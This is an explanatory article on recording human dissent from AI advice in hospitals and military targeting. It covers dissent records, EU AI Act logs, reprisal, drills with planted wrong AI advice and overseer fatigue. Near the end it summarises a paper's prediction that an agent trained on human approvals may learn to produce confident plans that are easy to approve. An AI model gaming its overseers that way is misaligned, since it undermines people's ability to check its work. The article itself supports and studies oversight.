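What investigators learned also spread slowly. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had let only a few officers see the interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that leaders had held off for months on ordering the usual detailed intelligence review.

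Somebody also needs the job of reading such records. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's staff for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Their programme, which began in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

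### What a dissent record should contain

A useful record gives someone who wasn't involved enough information to reconsider the decision. An illustrative record for the patient whose junior doctor suspected internal bleeding after an operation could look like this.

| Part | Recorded at the time | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Who dissented | Junior doctor, surgical ward, 14:10 | Anyone who agreed |
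| On what evidence | Pulse still 120 after a litre of fluid | Blood test results |
| What the team decided, and why | Treat as dehydration, because she has drunk almost nothing since yesterday | Options the team rejected |
| When to look again | If her pressure falls below 90, and at the evening handover | What happened, and any new review date |
| Which system must show it | Her monitoring chart and the handover list | Her discharge letter, if the question is still open |

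The name lets the next doctor know whom to ask and whether two objections came from the same person. The evidence should be something another person can check. The team's reason matters because it may stop being true. If the patient drinks normally all afternoon and her blood pressure stays low, the evening doctor can see that dehydration no longer explains the low pressure.

A calendar date is the simplest trigger for reviewing a dissent, but it suits slow changes better than emergencies. The record can also name an event, such as a fall in blood pressure, or a proposed use of the disputed information. For the Minab note, the most important trigger was a proposal to target the site. Anyone making that proposal should have had to answer the note first. An answer could be as short as "Compared with this month's image; the building is a school; removed from the list."

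Software can show the record at the right moment only if it can link entries about the same thing. Hospitals can link them by patient number and militaries by a building's coordinates, though in Minab this would have required separate coordinates for the school and the base. A record filed under the analyst's name or the date of a meeting is much harder to connect with a later decision.

The designers must also decide how strongly the software should discourage a risky order. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a 2010 trial with doctors who ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases when an alert almost completely blocked it, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

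The software can reasonably block an irreversible action, such as a strike on a fixed building, until someone answers the note. When treatment is urgent, it should show the note but let the doctor continue, and a colleague can review the choice soon afterwards.

### Capture it in under a minute and complete it later

Software can fill in much of the record by itself. It already has the time, the patient, the people logged in, the AI's recommendation and any first answers that it saved. The people only need to add what the software can't know:

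1. The dissenter states the evidence in one sentence, which takes about ten seconds.
2. The decider states the decision and the reason, in another ten.
3. One of them names the sign or time for another look, in five.
4. The dissenter checks the text on the screen and confirms it, in ten.

This takes 35 seconds. If someone already wrote a dissent line for the decider, that line can go into the record, and the first step takes no time.

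Recording a disagreement shouldn't delay treatment. In a cardiac arrest, a nurse can tap one button to mark the moment of disagreement, and the team can fill in the details once the patient is stable. If there is an audio recording of the room, the mark also shows where to listen.

The dissenter's evidence and the decider's reason need to be on record before anyone knows the outcome, because learning the outcome can change how people remember their earlier judgments. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a doctor who learns that the patient was bleeding may remember having been less sure about dehydration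 than they were.

Later additions to a record of dissent should sit beside the original text, with their own timestamps, and never replace it. The end of the shift is a sensible deadline for completing the record, since the team is still there to answer questions. An AI system can draft the text from a recording of the conversation for the dissenter to approve.

Recording every disagreement would make the important ones hard to find. A team can record dissent only when it would have changed the action and a mistake could do serious harm, or when the same question is likely to come up again. Recording two such cases in a shift at 35 seconds each takes 70 seconds, while recording 40 trivial alerts at ten seconds each takes nearly seven minutes and often produces useless notes.

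### Reasons that nobody can use

Hospital prescribing software often prompts doctors to type a reason when they override a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. In 2007, Amy Grizzle and colleagues published an analysis of 291,890 such overrides in US hospitals for military veterans. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious warnings, yet 53% of the responses to those warnings gave no reason. The researchers judged only 20% of the reasons clinically useful to someone checking the order.

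A field like this records only that someone pressed a key. It can't distinguish a doctor who had a good reason but no time to type it from one who hadn't read the warning. The override itself is weak evidence of a mistake. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined a sample of overrides from outpatient clinics and judged about half appropriate.

Typed reasons can be valuable when someone reads them. Skye Aaron and colleagues (2019) reviewed the comments on 120 alert rules, each with at least ten comments, and found that 62 of the rules were malfunctioning. The number of comments didn't help identify the broken rules, but ranking the rules using a list of words that irritated doctors use put 16 broken ones in the top 20. Those doctors were in effect dissenting from the software, and many were right, but the rules had not been fixed.

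Asking a better question may help more than requiring an answer. Clinicians can answer "What do you know about this patient that the alert doesn't account for?" with a checkable fact, whereas a field labelled "Reason for override" invites entries like "aware" or a full stop. The software should also accept "no time" as an answer and send the case to a colleague for review that day. "No time" is more useful than an invented reason, and many such answers from one ward would show managers that its staff are overloaded. These suggestions are inferred from how the old fields failed, so a hospital should try them on a few alerts first.

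Old objections can be wrong too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that about 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy, but fewer than 1% of the population are truly allergic. Some of these patients were never allergic, and many others lose the allergy over the years. Patients who keep the label may receive antibiotics that work less well or have more side effects. A system that brings back old objections should therefore also let people mark them as resolved. A doctor who tests a patient and finds no allergy should mark the old note as resolved but keep it visible with the test result, so that nobody copies the allergy back from an older file.

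### What the EU AI Act requires software to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties, like the rule that two people must confirm a face match, start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

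The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification. For each use, the log must include the start and end times, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. So an investigator could find out which two officers confirmed a match. But the Act doesn't require the log to include their reasons, or any doubt one of them had before agreeing.

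A company can comply fully with the Act and still have no record of dissent. Its logs are likely to be in a technical archive that the next decision-maker never opens. Keeping logs for six months is enough to investigate many accidents, but the Minab note was more than six years old when the missiles hit. The Act wouldn't have applied there anyway, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

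The logs can still be a good basis for dissent records because they show what the AI recommended and when, which people often misremember. A dissent record can point to the relevant log entry. If privacy law requires the organisation to delete the raw log, it may be able to keep the short dissent record for longer if it has a reason the law accepts.

### Blame and reprisal

Written dissent can hurt the person who wrote it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that, according to one source who spoke to CNN, leaders had not ordered the detailed review of the Minab strike because the Pentagon wanted to avoid repeating an earlier dispute. After US attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote an assessment that contradicted President Trump's claim that the attacks had "obliterated" the programme. The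 press learned of it, the White House and the defence secretary were angry, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job.

This is one unnamed person's account, and the order of events doesn't prove why Kruse was fired. But staff can still infer that it was punishment, and an analyst who expects the same may leave doubts out of the file. A record is also a risk to the decision-maker, because it may later show that they overruled a correct warning. Both people then have a motive to settle the disagreement in conversation and leave it unrecorded.

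Aviation has tried to remove the fear of punishment. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes and other hazards to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing a report. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Such a system works well for finding hazards that many crews face, but less well for warnings about a single patient or building, because removing the identifying details makes it hard to connect the warning with the next decision about that patient or building.

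Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, reports that hospitals prepare for recognised safety organisations are confidential, and courts generally can't order their release. This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical file. A doctor can therefore put the clinical evidence in the file, where the next doctor will need it, and send any criticism of a colleague's behaviour to the safety organisation.

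EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer that treats a whistleblower badly after a report has to prove that it had another reason. This helps someone who reports an illegal system, but not a nurse who disagrees with one lawful triage score, because the nurse has not reported a breach. Legal protection also tends to arrive months after the harm to a career.

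For everyday dissent, separating the evidence from the dissenter's name may be more practical. The next person to decide sees "pulse still 120 after a litre of fluid" and the dissenter's role, while a records officer holds the name and can pass on questions. In a small team, the role may identify the person, so managers also need a rule against using these records in appraisals, whether the dissenter turns out to be right or wrong.

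Hiding the whole record protects people, but it also keeps information from those who make the next decision. Commanders planning further strikes on Iran needed to know that entries in the target database could be ten years old and that Maven might not warn them. That information can be shared without naming the officers whom investigators interviewed.

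## Test whether the procedure works

A hospital can put a dissent line on every screen and teach everyone the two-challenge rule without changing its decisions. An auditor can check whether the procedure affects decisions by counting what happens in real cases and running drills with deliberately wrong AI advice.

### Telling a working procedure from a formality

Suppose two emergency departments each made 1,000 decisions with AI advice last month. In each, the AI was wrong 50 times, staff recorded 60 dissents from its advice, and hearing and checking them took 240 minutes.

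| Measure | Formula | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with recorded dissent | Decisions with dissent ÷ all decisions | 60/1,000 = 6% | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| Dissents borne out | Dissents that proved right ÷ dissents with a known outcome | 20/60 = 33% | 20/60 = 33% |
| Correct overrides | Wrong AI advice overridden ÷ all wrong AI advice | 16/50 = 32% | 2/50 = 4% |
| Wrong overrides | Right AI advice overridden ÷ all right AI advice | 6/950 = 0.6% | 1/950 = 0.1% |
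| Minutes added per decision | Extra minutes ÷ all decisions | 240/1,000 = 0.24 | 240/1,000 = 0.24 |
| Errors caught per hour of delay | Correct overrides ÷ hours added | 16/4 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

In Department B, the deciders almost never change their decisions, although a third of the objections are right. An auditor who counted only the dissent forms would still rate the departments equally.

Wrong overrides also do harm. If each does as much harm as a caught error would have done, Department A avoids a net ten errors for 240 minutes of delay, or one for every 24 minutes. If each error does 100 units of harm, the procedure is worthwhile when delay does less than about 4.2 units of harm a minute. The delay averages only 0.24 minutes per decision, but each disputed decision took four extra minutes, which would be far too long for some patients.

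The number of AI errors is the hardest figure to obtain because nobody objected to 30 of the 50. The department can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of undisputed decisions. If reviewers check 100 of the 940 undisputed decisions and find 3 errors, the best estimate is 28 errors among the 940, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 80.

Timing each stage shows where the delay arises. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes timing three stages separately when people review the work of AI agents: from the agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix. A hospital could likewise measure how long it takes for someone to object, for the decider to answer, and for the treatment to change.

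### Why a wrong dissent may be worth hearing

The triage nurse should act on even a 6% chance of a heart attack. About 94 in 100 warnings given at that level of risk will turn out to be wrong, but she will still have been right to object each time, given what she knew.

A very high share of correct dissents can be a bad sign. If 95% prove right, staff are probably keeping their less certain doubts to themselves. A more informative test is to ask dissenters, when they object, for a rough probability that they are right, and later check whether objections rated at 20% prove right about one time in five.

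Hindsight distorts these reviews. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists judged the care in written cases, some of which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. They were much less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Reviewers should therefore judge an objection before they learn the outcome, using the record made at the time.

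Outcomes are often missing, too. If the team accepts a warning and changes the treatment, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a department knows the outcome of only 40 of its 60 dissents, and 15 of those 40 proved right. That is 37.5% of the known cases, but the share of all 60 could be from 25% to 58%. The department should report that range and try to trace the missing patients, because they may differ from the rest.

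### Drills with planted wrong advice

In a drill, the organisers know the advice is wrong because they planted it. Laboratories already take a similar test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that they face sanctions unless they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. A hospital should plant wrong treatment advice only in simulations, since a missed error in a real file could kill a patient.

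The closest published example is *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing AI advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of each doctor's six patients by recommending extreme over- or underdoses.

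The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Including the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%. But the doctors had asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so some of the later requests may have had nothing to do with the AI.

They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 5% of recommendations in real use were unsafe, doctors with these rates would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Some of the safe ones may have been stopped because of ordinary differences of opinion, since sepsis has no single correct dose. A drill still needs to include plenty of correct advice, because otherwise a team could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

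In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe advice gave in. A drill can use the same method to test whether a correct objection survives pressure from a colleague.

The doctors in this study had no time limit, though the researchers had allowed for about seven minutes per patient. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* suggests that a time limit would lower the score. With less time, people were less accurate on trials where the system was wrong, but they were no more likely to switch to its wrong answer after seeing it. Instead, their own first judgements seem to have got worse. A drill for a 60-second decision should therefore have a 60-second limit, with the usual noise and interruptions.

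### Choosing the errors and scoring the team

The planted errors have to be hard enough to find that good teams catch more of them than poor teams do. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, which found the first versions too easily. The better versions often deleted something, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. A hospital could similarly leave an allergy out of an AI summary while keeping it in the patient's file.

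*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) used three kinds of wrong advice about which law an illegal post had broken: a near miss, an overbroad category and an irrelevant provision. A prescribing drill could include a slightly wrong dose, a drug too general for the infection and a treatment for another disease. Specialists should try the cases first. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that the doctors who did so in the intensive-care study agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

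People also need to practise with an AI that fails to warn them when it should. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later overlooked fewer faults that the system had not reported, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

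The organisers should score each step separately, because noticing an error doesn't guarantee acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). If a team member notices 80% of planted errors, voices 70% of those, and persuades the decider on 80% of the ones they voice, the team stops only 45% of the errors. If that person voiced 90% of the errors they noticed, the team would stop 58%.

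A team can get a perfect score on 30 drills and still have a true miss rate of about 10%. A team that misses 10% of such errors on average has a 4% chance of completing 30 drills without a miss, and a team that misses 5% has a 21% chance. After *n* drills with no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a miss.

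That calculation assumes the drills are independent and resemble real cases. It also covers only the kinds of error the organisers thought of, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. Few organisations publish such results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no public test of the people at the leading AI companies who review what AI monitors flag.

### Does team training save patients?

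Team training has more evidence from real patients than any other part of a dissent procedure. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) examines a programme of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Surgical teams learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after operations. Each hospital had two months of preparation, a day of training and a year of quarterly coaching.

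Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in 74 trained hospitals and by 7% in 34 that had not yet had the training. However, the trained hospitals started with a higher risk-adjusted death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. After matching hospitals with similar starting points, Neily and colleagues estimated that the decline was about 50% greater with training.

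Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, which supports a real effect. But the order of training depended partly on how ready the hospitals were, and ready hospitals may have been improving anyway. The hospitals also reported their own briefings, and nobody audited those reports. Even if the programme saved lives, its effect may have come from the checklists rather than from people speaking up. Several teams said a briefing had revealed that a patient was on blood thinners. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) also found fewer complications, but it used data from the same programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

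A randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues was less encouraging. The share of patients who died or had major complications fell from 8.8% to 5.5% in 16 hospitals with team training, and from 7.9% to 5.4% in 15 without it. The difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance. Without the second group, the training would have looked very effective. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* attributes the result to flaws in the trial. The trial's confidence interval for deaths is also wide enough to include a large benefit. The same review describes a study by Forse and colleagues in which deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% after training but had risen to 1.5% a year later.

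Pooled studies give stronger evidence that crew resource management training changes behaviour than that it saves lives. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (2014) combined 20 studies from acute care. Training improved attitudes by only 0.22 standard deviations but behaviour by 1.25, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 89% of untrained people. There was too little evidence to show an effect on patients or any lasting benefit. *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, pooled 16 studies that measured reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour rather than accidents.

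Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016), in *Saving Lives*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a much larger set of studies (129). Medical Xpress' *Team-trained health care staff can reduce patient deaths by 15 percent* (2016) gives their main results as 15% fewer deaths and 19% fewer medical errors. The Duclos trial is a reason for caution, because improvements already under way may look like effects of training in any study without a comparison group.

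TeamSTEPPS, the US programme that teaches CUS and the two-challenge rule, has a similar evidence base. In *Enhancing Teamwork and Patient Safety Through TeamSTEPPS*, Velez, Costa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 studies and concluded that the programme may strengthen teamwork, and that continuous training works better in the long term than short courses. They did not assess the quality of the studies. AHRQ, which helped develop the programme, calls it "highly effective", a stronger claim than this review can support.

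No published study appears to have measured a full dissent procedure with AI in live urgent work. Results from ordinary team training may not carry over, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well. A hospital group that introduces the procedure gradually could help provide the missing evidence by choosing at random which departments start first.

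### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Between drills, routine data can show signs that a procedure is becoming a formality. Each sign also has a harmless explanation, so a manager should investigate before blaming anyone.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No dissents for months | The AI has improved | Run a drill with a planted error |
| Approvals too fast for reading | The person had already read the file | See when they first opened it |
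| The same override reason every time | One faulty alert keeps appearing | Review 20 of those cases |
| Dissent from only one person | That person sees different information | Collect everyone's answers separately |
| Falling accuracy without AI | The recent cases were harder | Repeat a fixed set of test cases |

A department can set the thresholds with simple arithmetic. If it usually records dissent in 6% of decisions, the chance of recording none in 50 decisions is less than 5%. A 400-word summary takes about 100 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after 15 seconds can't have read it all.

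The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to accept an unsafe practice because it doesn't immediately cause a disaster. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and NASA had gradually accepted the damage as normal.

A ward may similarly skip separate first answers on one busy night, see no harm and soon skip them every night. If skipping the step adds a 1-in-200 chance of a serious error each time, the ward has a 61% chance of skipping it 100 times without causing one. Managers should therefore count how often staff skip the step, even when nothing goes wrong.

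### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

A procedure that works this year may fail later because the people using it have lost the skill to spot errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge they need to judge it. If developers train the system on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to approve.

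They suggest planting known errors in the agent's work and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend regular work without AI, and tracking whether review times and disagreements fall.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither measures whether people miss more errors after months of overseeing agents. The training loop is a prediction. The argument also combines tiredness with loss of skill, which need different remedies. A break may restore attention, but it can't restore a skill that someone hasn't used for a year.

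Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring staff is a form of surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can leave the screen open for longer.

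Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence of skill loss. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

Loss of skill matters less if the AI is reliable and another safeguard catches its errors. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that better automated checking lowers the return on human checking skill, so an organisation may stop paying for practice just as its staff need it more. The hospital can check at little cost whether the triage nurse's unaided judgement is getting worse by comparing her first answers, given before she sees the software's score, with what happened to the patients.
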